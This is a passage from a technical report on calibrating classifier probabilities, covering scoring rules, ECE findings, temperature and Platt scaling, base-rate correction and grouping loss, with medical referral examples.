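When all thresholds are equally likely, the average cost of acting on the output for a lesion is half the output's squared error. The Brier score is therefore twice the average cost across all lesions. For example, a benign lesion with an output of 0.70 has a squared error of 0.49 and an average cost of 0.245.

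*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966). The paper's main theorem leaves out the factor of two, which the proof in its appendix includes, but the omission doesn't affect comparisons between models. The paper also gives a similar formula for log loss, which adds up the same costs but weights each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as a threshold of 0.5. This weighting is the same as treating all thresholds as equally likely on the logit scale.

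The average over all thresholds includes many that nobody would use. A doctor who would biopsy at 1% has no interest in how a model performs at a threshold of 90%, and medical statisticians have criticised the Brier score for this reason. Flores and colleagues answer with a version that covers only the thresholds from a to b. Before computing the squared errors, the analyst moves every output below a up to a and every output above b down to b. With clip(·) for this operation, the average cost is

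[mean of (y − clip(s))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²] / (2(b − a)).

For thresholds from 0.01 to 0.1, a benign lesion with an output of 0.70 has an average cost of (0.01 − 0.0001)/0.18, or 0.055. The doctor takes the biopsy at every threshold in this range, so this is the average cost of a false alarm.

Restricting the Brier score to a relevant range of thresholds can reverse a comparison between models. Flores and colleagues tested four models that predict breast cancer risk, which doctors use to decide who should take the preventive drug tamoxifen. Guidelines recommend treatment thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. One model, adjusted to work at a threshold of 2%, had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the other three. When the score was restricted to thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, the same model was the best, scoring about 18% lower than the others. Choosing by the ordinary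 Brier score or by log loss would have meant rejecting this model, even though it led to the best treatment decisions.

Even the restricted score has a flaw for a bank, because the costs c and 1 − c always add up to one, so every case has the same total stakes. In Elkan's card example, the costs of the two errors add up to about $50 for a $10 payment and $1,060 for a $1,000 payment, but a Brier score gives both payments equal weight. Flores and colleagues state a related limitation, that their interpretation assumes a miss does the same harm at every threshold. A bank that knows the amounts can do better by applying its own decision rule to held-out payments and adding up the actual costs.

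### What do researchers report instead?

Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to survey how 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences evaluated two-class models. Accuracy was the most common measure at ICML and FAccT, where more than half of the relevant papers used it. The AUC was the most common at CHIL, a health conference. Fewer than 15% used a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. An automated survey will misclassify some papers, but those errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

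Flores and colleagues argue that few users need what the common measures assess. Accuracy equals one minus twice the average cost at c = 0.5, so it measures the quality of decisions only if a false alarm is exactly as bad as a miss. The AUC suits a hospital that must fill a limited number of intensive-care beds with the patients most at risk, because only the order of the patients matters. But doctors usually decide about each patient separately, and they often disagree on the threshold. Flores and colleagues recommend proper scoring rules for this situation.

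They also object to the common advice to report the AUC for ranking together with the ECE for calibration. The two numbers share no unit, so a user can't determine from them whether a model with a better AUC and a worse ECE is the better choice. An analyst can determine this from the Brier score or log loss, for a stated range of thresholds, and can split either one into refinement error and calibration error.

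This criticism seems right when the ECE is used to choose between models. The ECE is still useful for estimating roughly how much too high or too low the outputs are on average, provided the analyst also reports the direction. Most of the published evidence on deep networks uses it. Some fields have hardly any evidence at all. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers that each presented a large pretrained model for satellite images, and none of the papers reported a measure of calibration.

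### Image classifiers since 2017

Guo and colleagues began their 2017 paper with a surprise. An earlier study, by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana in 2005, had found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. The much larger networks of 2017 did not. These are some of the values Guo and colleagues measured before any correction, with 15 bins of equal width:

| Data | Network | ECE |
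|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet, 5 layers | 3.0% |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.4% |

LeNet is a small design from the 1990s, and by 2017 deep networks called ResNets had largely replaced such designs. People often cite the first two rows as proof that modern networks are overconfident, but the other rows show that calibration also depends heavily on the data. The 110-layer ResNet's ECE was three and a half times as high on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, and the larger ResNet on ImageNet was about as well calibrated as LeNet on CIFAR-100. Most of the networks in the study had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

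The low ECE for house numbers is less impressive given the network's low error rate. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so a network that is overconfident in every bin can't have an ECE above its error rate. The house-number network misclassified only 1.98% of the images, and its ECE was 22% of that rate. A news classifier in the same study had an ECE of 0.85% and an error rate of 2.97%, a ratio of 29%. Comparing ECEs across tasks of different difficulty is therefore misleading, and Guo and colleagues don't treat the two low values as real exceptions.

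In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer and colleagues tested newer image classifiers and found that the trend had reversed. The newest models, notably those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. A convolutional network such as a ResNet applies the same small filters across the whole image. A Vision Transformer, one of the newer designs, divides the image into patches and computes how they relate to each other. The newer models were also more accurate, which suggested that improving accuracy might also solve the calibration problem.

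Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older networks on ImageNet with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. As in 2017, the newer networks were more accurate but less well calibrated, though this time they were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while a Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 77%, more than nine points below its accuracy.

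Chance explains little of this difference, because the test set had about 45,000 images. The bins don't explain it either. Hekler and colleagues used 15 bins with equal numbers of images, so their values aren't strictly comparable with those from 2017, but they got the same pattern with 25 and 50 bins. The cause is less clear, because the six networks differ in design, pretraining data and regularisation, and Hekler and colleagues didn't try to separate these influences. Regularisation can lower confidence too far, as described above.

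They suggest that underconfidence may be an advantage in medicine, where cautious predictions are often preferable, but this is doubtful when a rare class has a low decision threshold. With two classes, a confidence in "harmless" that is nine points too low makes the probability of melanoma nine points too high, which puts every harmless spot far above a biopsy threshold of 0.01. Label smoothing can have the same effect. If the network instead predicts "melanoma", underconfidence makes the cancer look less likely than it is. Underconfident outputs are cautious only in that they are closer to each other, and whether they lead to cautious decisions depends on the costs of the errors.

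### Medical images

The pattern changed again when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of these designs on medical images. They used 780 breast ultrasound images, 5,586 chest X-rays of children, the 10,015 skin images of HAM10000 and 109,309 retinal scans. On all four sets, the two convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers (Vision Transformer and BEiT). On ImageNet, by contrast, ConvNeXt had been poorly calibrated and the Vision Transformer well calibrated.

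This result is fairly convincing for networks fine-tuned in this way because it held across four very different kinds of image. It is weaker evidence about convolutional networks in general, because there were only two networks of each type. The result for the smallest set is also somewhat doubtful, because with fewer than 1,000 test images even a perfectly calibrated network can have an ECE of several hundredths by chance.

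In the abstract they submitted in June 2025, Hekler and colleagues call the newer networks "foundation models" and describe them as underconfident without limiting this to a type of data. In the full paper, they call them "current-generation models" and say that higher accuracy went with worse calibration only on image collections gathered from the web. The medical results don't support expecting a fine-tuned medical network to be underconfident, though someone who read only the abstract might expect it.

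### When the data change

All these values come from test cases that resemble the training cases. When a model is used on data that differ from these, which is called distribution shift, its confidence usually rises relative to its accuracy. This worsens the calibration of an overconfident network but can improve that of an underconfident one.

Hekler and colleagues observed both effects when they tested their ImageNet networks on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected by the same procedure. The ECE of the older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051, while that of the newer ones fell by 0.022 to 0.037. The newer networks were less accurate on these photographs than before, so their low confidence happened to fit their accuracy better. Their ECE also fell as the researchers added more blur, fog and other artificial damage to the images.

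The improvement didn't carry over to skin images. When Hekler and colleagues added 15 kinds of artificial damage to the HAM10000 images, such as black corners and stray lettering, calibration worsened along with accuracy for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They concluded that the robustness on ImageNet came from training, particularly pretraining on large amounts of similar data, rather than the networks' design.

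Many users now take a large pretrained network, keep its weights fixed and train only a new final layer on its features. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) did this with 15 pretrained networks to sort white blood cells into five types. They trained the final layers on images from one collection and tested them on that collection and on three others, which came from different microscopes and laboratories.

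| | Same collection | Three other collections |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.004 | 0.35 |
| Log loss | 0.03 | 3.2 |

The figures in the first column give no indication of how bad those in the second are. The log loss of 3.2 on the other collections is especially bad, because a model that ignored the image and gave each of the five types an output of 0.2 would have a log loss of only 1.61. Anyone who needed probabilities for those collections would, on average, have done better with these equal outputs than with the model's.

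The networks made specific and confident mistakes. Two of them, pretrained on blood cells, recognised only 16% to 20% of the lymphocytes in one of the other collections and mistook others for neutrophils, another type of white cell. A network pretrained on general photographs still recognised 82%. The value of 0.004 may be somewhat too low. Sharma and Tapadiva had to divide the first collection by image because the public data don't consistently identify the patients, so cells from one patient could be in both the training and the test images. Such overlap can't explain a nearly ninetyfold difference.

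Lehmann and colleagues found much the same with satellite images. They trained new final layers on 16 fixed networks, some pretrained on satellite or aerial images and others on ordinary photographs. On two sets of clear colour images, the average ECE was 0.023 for the first group and 0.024 for the second. When they added heavy artificial cloud to the test images, the average rose to 0.44 for the first group and 0.25 for the second. Under cloud, the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images were more overconfident than the others. At the heaviest cloud, average accuracy across the classification tasks fell to 15%, and the networks remained overconfident.

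Roschewitz and colleagues tested eight tasks with real shifts, such as a change of mammography scanner or tissue stain. Networks they fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than networks they trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. A further test indicated that the gain came from the pretraining and not from the models' larger size. This is compatible with the results on blood cells and satellite images, which compared how pretrained networks did on familiar and on shifted data. A pretrained network may be the best one available and still be badly overconfident at a new hospital.

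Some pretrained models, such as CLIP and SigLIP, classify an image by measuring how similar it is to a written description of each class. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes the probabilities computed from the raw similarities as nearly uniform, so these models are underconfident from the start, whereas models trained on the task itself tend to become overconfident under shift. The probabilities are nearly uniform because the similarities vary so little. Suppose the similarity is 0.30 for the right class and 0.20 for each of nine others. Softmax then gives the right class an output of 0.11, barely more than the 0.10 it would get by chance. Multiplying all the similarities by 100 first would give it 0.9996. Such a model's confidence therefore depends almost entirely on the chosen multiplier.

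### Does the claim about poor probabilities hold?

Softmax outputs can be accurate probabilities, but nothing guarantees that they will be. The size and direction of the error vary with the model, its training and the data. For blood cells from the familiar microscope, the confidences were nearly perfect, but the same networks were off by 35 points at other laboratories, and ConvNext's error on ImageNet was in the opposite direction. Softmax was the last step in nearly all of these models, so it can't explain why their errors differ. Neither high accuracy nor a good result on the original test set reliably predicts the error, so somebody has to measure it for each model, on cases from the place where people will use it.

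When errors have unequal costs, the measurement should concentrate on outputs near the decision thresholds, which requires more cases than a typical test set holds. Suppose a clinic wants to know whether 1% of spots with a melanoma output of about 0.01 are malignant. If so, it should expect 10 melanomas among 1,000 such spots, with a standard error of about 3, so it could hardly tell a true rate of 1% from one of 1.5%. With 10,000 such spots, it should expect 100 melanomas, with a standard error of about 10, and could easily tell the two rates apart.

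## Can the outputs be corrected after training?

Developers can often correct a network's outputs without retraining it. They keep the weights fixed, run the network on labelled cases it hasn't trained on, and fit a function that turns its outputs into better probabilities. Training cases are unsuitable because even extreme outputs look justified on them. The corrections below differ mainly in how many parameters they fit. They all give cases with identical outputs the same corrected probabilities, so they can't fix errors that differ between those cases.

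### One lesion, two decisions

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before softmax:

output for class k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

Suppose a two-class network gives a lesion a malignancy logit of −4 relative to the benign class. The output for "malignant" is then 1/(1 + e⁴), or 0.018. If the temperature fitted on held-out cases is 2, dividing the logit by it gives −2, and the output rises to 0.119. If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold for referral is 1/21, or 0.048, so the correction changes the decision from no referral to referral.

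| | Raw output, 0.018 | Corrected output, 0.119 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of dismissing the patient | 0.36 | 2.38 |
| Expected cost of referring the patient | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Cheaper decision | dismiss | refer |

If the corrected probability is right, a doctor who trusts the raw output loses the equivalent of 1.50 needless referrals on average. The correction changes neither the more probable class, which is still "benign", nor the ranking of the lesions.

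The threshold corresponds to a logit of about −3, which becomes a cut-off of about −6 on the raw logit when the temperature is 2. The correction therefore changes the decision for every lesion with a raw logit between −6 and −3, or a raw output between 0.0025 and 0.048. For any threshold p*, the cut-off on the raw logit is T · log(p*/(1 − p*)), so the same temperature also works when each case has its own threshold.

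### Fitting the temperature

The usual method picks the T with the lowest cross-entropy loss on the held-out cases. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, work with the inverse, β = 1/T. For one case with true class y and corrected outputs q_k, the loss changes with β at the rate

Σ_k q_k z_k − z_y.

The first term is the logit the outputs predict for the true class, and the second is its actual logit. The average loss is lowest where the two terms are equal on average. This loss is also convex in β, so a simple search finds the minimum. Guo and colleagues' search took ten steps and a fraction of a second.

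Suppose every held-out lesion has a logit of 4 or −4, and the network's prediction is right for 88.1% of them. The best temperature then makes the confidence 0.881, so T = 4/log(0.881/0.119) = 2.

The fit breaks down if the network makes no errors on the held-out cases. The loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the correction pushes every output to 0 or 1. This can easily happen with a small set, since a network with 99% accuracy has a 13% chance of classifying 200 cases without an error. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at 1 or above, or adding a little smoothing to the fit.

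Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature scaling for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician David Cox, who used the same parameter, β, to test two-class forecasts in 1958. A fitted β below 1 meant that the probabilities "vary too much", which is also the usual complaint about deep networks.

The held-out labels also have to be right. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that fitting to one label per case assumes one correct answer, which is wrong where annotators genuinely disagree. If each label is the opinion of one randomly chosen annotator, the fit still targets the right frequencies of opinion. But if each label is a majority vote, a lesion on which experts split six to four is treated as certain, and the fitted temperature will be too low.

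### Adding an intercept

With two classes, a temperature always leaves an output of 0.5 where it is and moves the others towards it or away from it. This is a serious limitation when the two kinds of error are unequally common. Take 1,000 invented held-out lesions:

| Raw logit | Lesions | Malignant | Raw output | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 900 | 27 (3%) | 0.018 | 0.067 | 0.03 |
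| 4 | 100 | 60 (60%) | 0.982 | 0.933 | 0.60 |

The network is wrong about 67 lesions, so the fitted temperature is about 1.5 and the scaled confidence is 0.933 for every lesion. Accuracy is also 0.933, so the ECE is zero. But the probabilities are wrong for both groups, and the decision for the larger group is worse than before scaling. At the threshold of 0.048, a doctor using the raw outputs dismisses the 900 patients in that group and misses 27 cancers, at a cost of 540. A doctor using the temperature-scaled outputs refers all 900, at a cost of 873.

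Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for support vector machines, fits a slope and an intercept:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·z + b))).

Here a = 0.49 and b = −1.54 give both groups exactly the right probability. The intercept adds only one parameter, and a rare class seems a good reason to include it.

Platt scaling can still fail if the true log-odds aren't a straight-line function of the logit. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simple case with two classes, where the logits within each class follow a bell curve. If the two curves are equally wide, a straight line is exactly right. If their widths differ, the correct formula also contains the square of the logit, which adds a third parameter.

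### Binning and isotonic regression

Binning makes no assumption about the shape of the curve relating scores to probabilities. For the charity's donors, Zadrozny and Elkan sorted the cases by score, divided them into ten bins of equal size, and gave each new case the frequency of the class in the bin where its score fell. Most classifiers need separate data for the binning, though Zadrozny and Elkan judged that naive Bayes could reuse its training cases.

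Using more bins avoids giving the same probability to cases with quite different risks, but leaves fewer cases for estimating each frequency. Equal-sized bins have a worse problem with rare classes because they limit how high the output can be. With ten bins, even a bin that contains all the positives has a frequency of only ten times the base rate. If one spot in 3,744 is a melanoma, the highest possible output is 0.0027, so a doctor with a biopsy threshold of 0.01 would never take a biopsy, however well the network ranks the spots.

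Isotonic regression determines the bins, including their number, from the data. It finds the step function with the smallest squared error among those that never fall as the score rises. Each case starts with its own outcome, 0 or 1, as its value. Wherever a higher-scoring neighbour has a lower value, the method merges the two and gives both the average of their outcomes, repeating this until no such pair remains. If five lesions in order of score have the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, the fitted values are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1. The method can create ties between cases but never reverses their order.

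The two lowest-scoring lesions now have a melanoma probability of exactly zero, so no cost of a miss, however large, would justify a biopsy of either. If a later case with that output is a melanoma, the log loss becomes infinite. Berta and colleagues found that isotonic regression did very poorly on log loss for this reason but was competitive with temperature scaling on the Brier score.

Both methods handle more than two classes by fitting one curve per class and dividing the results by their sum. This can change which class has the highest probability, and Guo and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy.

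### From one parameter to ten thousand

Vector scaling gives each class its own slope and intercept, v_k·z_k + b_k, before softmax. That makes 2K parameters for K classes. Matrix scaling replaces the logits with **Wz** + **b**, so that every class's logit can affect every other class's output, and it has K(K + 1) parameters. Guo and colleagues compared these methods by ECE:

| Correction | 110-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 110-layer ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 152-layer ResNet, ImageNet |
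|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| Binning | 0.6% | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.8% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Vector scaling | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Matrix scaling | 1.0% | 25.5% | did not converge |

The 1.3% on CIFAR-100 is about what a perfectly calibrated network would score by chance on 10,000 test images, so a single parameter removed nearly all the error this measure can detect. The slopes fitted by vector scaling were almost the same for every class, which made it effectively the same as temperature scaling. This fits the earlier account of overconfidence, in which late training mostly scales up all the logits together.

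Matrix scaling failed with 100 classes because it had too little data. Guo and colleagues fitted its 10,100 parameters to 5,000 images. With ten classes it has only 110 parameters, and it did no harm. On ImageNet it would have needed about a million parameters. They concluded that a correction with tens of thousands of parameters will overfit a small held-out set even with regularisation.

Later work on a wider range of networks supports temperature scaling, with exceptions. Hekler and colleagues used it to cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet from 0.094 to 0.016. ConvNeXt was underconfident, so the correction had to make its outputs more extreme. The Vision Transformer's ECE fell only from 0.038 to 0.021, and that of a related design, the Swin Transformer, hardly changed. Isotonic regression and smooth curves called splines did better than temperature scaling on ImageNet.

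The order reversed on medical images, where temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable methods. The gains were similar to those on ordinary photographs for skin images, but smaller for breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and retinal scans. Hekler and colleagues suspect that elaborate methods suit natural images better. Small held-out sets are at least as likely a reason, since the whole ultrasound collection has only 780 images.

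### Newer corrections

Berta and colleagues challenge the conclusion that corrections with many parameters must overfit. Their method, structured matrix scaling, first applies a temperature and then fits a matrix, starting from one that makes no further change. Separate penalties limit the class slopes, the intercepts and the effects of one class on another. The penalties are stronger when there are more parameters and weaker when there are more held-out cases, so with little data the method stays close to plain temperature scaling.

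On CIFAR-100, with the 110-layer ResNet, ordinary matrix scaling raised the log loss by 35. The structured version lowered it by 0.608, but temperature scaling lowered it by 0.602, so the structured version's 10,000 or so extra parameters increased the reduction by only 1%. For the five-layer LeNet, the extra parameters roughly doubled the reduction, from 0.134 to 0.273. The extra flexibility is useful when a network's errors differ from class to class, and a user can find that out only by trying both methods on held-out cases that weren't used to fit them.

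Zhang and colleagues instead use a correction that cannot reorder a case's classes. Their method sorts each case's logits from smallest to largest, multiplies the one in position r by w_r and adds b_r. Neither w_r nor b_r can decrease as r increases, which preserves the order. Like vector scaling, the method has 2K parameters, but each applies to a position in the sorted list rather than to a class. For an Inception network on ImageNet, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 18.3% to 5.4%, vector scaling raised it to 27.9%, and a variant of their method reduced it to 0.6%.

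They argue that a correction should adjust confidence without changing the order of the classes. In their tests, vector scaling and isotonic regression lowered accuracy, and lowered it more when there were fewer held-out cases. The predictions that changed were mostly ones that were already uncertain. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction of the form **Wz** + **b** that never changes the predicted class.

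When error costs differ, keeping the predicted class has little value in itself, since the doctor in the first example refers patients whose predicted class is "benign". Requiring the correction to keep it mainly guards against overfitting. However, parameters tied to positions rather than classes can't correct a network that underestimates the probability of melanoma in particular.

Vennos, Xing and Franck (2026), in *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions*, add a test of whether a correction is needed at all. Their formula compares each class j with a reference class K, where x is the original output and g the corrected one:

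log(g_j/g_K) = log δ_j + γ_j · log(x_j/x_K).

The correction has 2(K − 1) parameters, and with two classes it is Platt scaling. If every δ and γ equals 1, the probabilities stay the same, so the analyst can test whether the fitted values reduce the loss by more than chance would. With two classes, the total loss over the held-out cases has to fall by about 3 for significance at the 5% level. In one example, a network was 94% confident that a blurry picture showed a plane, and the correction lowered this to 80%.

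Temperature scaling can be applied using only the output probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro show that the logarithms of these probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant for each case. Softmax ignores this constant, so dividing either the logarithms or the logits by T before applying softmax gives the same result. Vennos and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method needs only probabilities, but this is not an advantage over temperature scaling.

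*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, covering nearly 2,000 combinations of model and data set. It ranked methods by how much they lowered the Brier score. No function of the outputs can reduce the refinement error, so any improvement must come from better calibration, and a method that erases useful distinctions between cases scores worse. Binning did well on ECE but often worsened the model's Brier score.

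For two classes, the best methods on average were Platt scaling, a version of it with a squared term, and the closely related beta calibration. For more than two classes, structured matrix scaling came first overall, but on data sets with exactly three, separate splines for each class did slightly better. The people who ran the comparison also designed structured matrix scaling and the squared version of Platt scaling, but they have published the data and code so others can check the results. Corrections helped image networks far more than they helped older methods for tables of data, such as decision trees. For those older methods on two-class tables, no correction was reliably better than leaving the outputs alone.

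### When the base rate changes

A correction fitted on held-out cases is right for the population those cases came from. Flores and colleagues note that developers often train medical models on more balanced classes than a clinic will see. If only the base rate differs, Elkan shows how to adjust the probabilities without retraining the model.

Let b be the base rate in the training population. By Bayes' theorem, P(1|x) = P(x|1)·b/P(x) and P(0|x) = P(x|0)·(1 − b)/P(x). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds:

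P(1|x)/P(0|x) = [P(x|1)/P(x|0)] · [b/(1 − b)].

The first factor measures how much more typical the features x are of class 1 than of class 0. If it stays the same in a new population with base rate b′, only the second factor changes, so

new odds = old odds · [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)].

If 50% of the training cases were malignant but only 1% of the clinic's cases are, the base-rate odds of malignancy are 1 in training and 1/99 in the clinic. The clinic should therefore divide the model's odds of malignancy for each case by 99.

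| Output of the model | Odds | Odds in the clinic | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1/99 | 0.010 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 4/99 | 0.039 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 9/99 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1 | 0.500 |

The probability threshold of 0.048 corresponds to a raw output of 0.83, so the clinic should refer patients whose raw output is above 0.83. For a patient with an output of 0.80, dismissal has an expected cost of 0.78 and referral has an expected cost of 0.96. If the clinic treated the raw outputs as probabilities, it would refer everyone with an output above 0.048.

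The correction subtracts log 99, or about 4.6, from every malignancy logit. Temperature scaling can't do this, because it leaves a logit of zero unchanged. With more than two classes, the correction adds log(b′_k/b_k) to the logit of each class k.

The two corrections can move a probability in opposite directions. In the first example, temperature scaling raised the lesion's probability of malignancy from 0.018 to 0.119. If half of the held-out lesions were malignant but only 1% are in the clinic, correcting for that difference lowers the odds of malignancy from 0.135 to 0.0014. Dismissing the patient then has an expected cost of 0.03, so the doctor should dismiss after all.

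The same formula corrects for deliberate rebalancing, and Haupt derives it for models trained on resampled data. It may also correct the fraud network described earlier, where extra weight on frauds inflated the probabilities. If training multiplied the loss on every fraud by some number, dividing the predicted odds of fraud by that number should undo the inflation, provided the outputs matched the reweighted frequencies.

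Elkan's theorem assumes that each class has the same mix of features in both populations, so the malignant lesions in the clinic must resemble those in the training set, and the benign ones must too. The two skin collections from the start of the report don't meet this condition. For a model trained on HAM10000 and used on the whole-body photographs, the formula would divide the odds by about 470 and turn an output of 0.9 into 0.019. But the benign spots in the photographs mostly look less suspicious than those in HAM10000. Fewer of them will get high scores by mistake, so a high score is stronger evidence of melanoma than the formula assumes, and 0.019 is probably too low. If the melanomas in the photographs are also earlier and fainter, the correct probability changes again.

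### When the images change

A new scanner, a different stain or a cloudy sky changes how the cases within a class look, and no simple formula corrects the outputs for that. According to *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026), Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that corrections for image classifiers get worse under such shifts.

Lehmann and colleagues fitted temperatures on clear satellite images, so the correction couldn't adjust for the artificial cloud in their tests. At the third of five cloud levels, the ECE of the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images was 0.400 without the correction and 0.403 with it. At the fourth and fifth levels, the correction raised the ECE, although it still lowered the log loss at the fifth.

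Under severe distribution shift, a correction can make calibration worse, especially for underconfident networks. Suppose a network is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 77%, roughly as ConvNeXt was on ImageNet. A fitted temperature raises the average confidence to 86%. If accuracy then drops to 77% on harder images and confidence doesn't change, the uncorrected network's average confidence matches its accuracy, while the corrected network is overconfident by nine percentage points.

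Hekler and colleagues observed this with EVA, another of the newer networks. At the two highest levels of artificial damage to the images, every correction they tried raised its ECE. Temperature scaling added 0.018 at the fourth level and 0.034 at the fifth. For ConvNeXt, the corrections still improved calibration on the newer photographs of ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, whose pictures were chosen because an older network misclassified them. ResNet and the Vision Transformer mostly continued to benefit.

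Roschewitz and colleagues found a partial remedy that needs no images from the new setting. They added a small number of unrelated texture photographs to the held-out cases before fitting the correction. For single networks, this was the most effective way to improve calibration under real shifts, whichever correction they used, and methods designed for shifts weren't necessarily better. But adding textures often worsened calibration on familiar images. For ensembles, they recommend leaving the textures out and correcting each network before averaging the outputs.

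A hospital with a new scanner can also refit the correction on its own labelled cases, and a correction with few parameters doesn't need many. When Zhang and colleagues cut the held-out set for CIFAR-100 from 5,000 images to as few as 500, the ECE of their method varied by less than 30%, and temperature scaling behaved similarly. But the classes in CIFAR-100 are equally common. If 1% of lesions are malignant, 500 cases would contain about five cancers, which is too few to estimate an intercept with any confidence.

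## Is a calibrated output the right probability for one case?

Suppose a two-class network gives 1,000 skin spots a melanoma output of 0.10, and 100 of them are melanomas. The output is perfectly calibrated, but calibration only describes the average over the thousand spots. Half of them might have features that give a 2% probability of melanoma, and the other half features that give 18%.

If missing a melanoma is 19 times as bad as making a needless referral, the threshold for referral is 0.05, so the doctor refers all 1,000 patients.

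| Spots | True probability given x | Expected cost of referral | Expected cost of dismissal | Cheaper decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.38 | dismiss |
| 500 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 3.42 | refer |

Each referral in the first row wastes 0.60 on average, for a total loss equal to the cost of 300 needless referrals. Temperature scaling and the other corrections can't reduce this loss, because they give all 1,000 spots the same new output.

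### Three parts of the error

Write s for the output, c for the frequency of the class among cases with that output, and p for P(y|x). With two classes, the Brier score splits into three averages:

mean of (s − y)² = mean of (s − c)² + mean of (c − p)² + mean of p(1 − p).

The cross terms vanish because c is the average of p among cases with the same output, and p is the average of y among cases with the same features. The first part is the calibration loss. The second is the grouping loss, which is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same output. The third is irreducible noise, which remains even if every output equals P(y|x). For the 1,000 spots, the three parts are 0, 0.0064 and 0.0836.

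The ten invented lesions from earlier show why the split is useful:

| | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.125 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.205 |
| Output B | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.240 |

Output A needs only a correction, which would lower its Brier score to 0.08. Output B is already calibrated, and no function of it can score below 0.24. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) derives the same split for log loss and every other proper scoring rule. The refinement error that Berta and colleagues use is the sum of the last two parts of this split, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining loss a better network could remove.

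A correction can even add grouping loss if it merges cases with different scores, as binning and isotonic regression do.

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that reports a confidence of 0.9 for every answer. Its answers are right 80% of the time, and the wrong ones all confuse minutes with hours. Lowering the confidence to 0.8 calibrates the model and reduces the squared error from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 is all grouping loss, because anyone who looks at the question can tell which answers will be wrong.

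### Measuring the grouping loss

Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss, because p can't be observed. They take cases with similar scores and use a decision tree to divide them into regions, based on the features in the network's second-to-last layer. They then measure how often the class occurs in each region, among cases the tree wasn't fitted to. If a score of 0.7 covers two equally large regions with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss at that score is at least 0.01. The loss is higher if p also varies within a region, which this method can't detect.

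The method subtracts two effects that would inflate the estimate. Small regions differ by chance, and cases binned together for their similar scores have some real differences that their exact scores already reflect.

"Beyond Calibration: Estimating the Grouping Loss of Modern Neural Networks" examines 15 image networks trained on ImageNet. Grouping loss is the error that arises when cases with the same confidence have different true probabilities. On ImageNet-R, a collection of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes, most of the networks had substantial grouping loss. Isotonic regression calibrated a small ConvNeXt network on average, but the network stayed strongly overconfident in one part of the feature space and underconfident in another. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the networks had little or no detectable grouping loss. A language model that sorted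 questions by topic also had grouping loss on topics it hadn't been trained on, with none detected on familiar ones.

The positive findings are more convincing than the negative ones, because a lower bound near zero doesn't show that the grouping loss is small. Evidence from language models suggests that the loss can be large even on familiar data. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports that recalibrating small models that predict text one character at a time recovered less than 1% of their estimated reducible loss. Nearly all the rest must come from information in the text that the models' outputs don't reflect.

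### How much does it cost?

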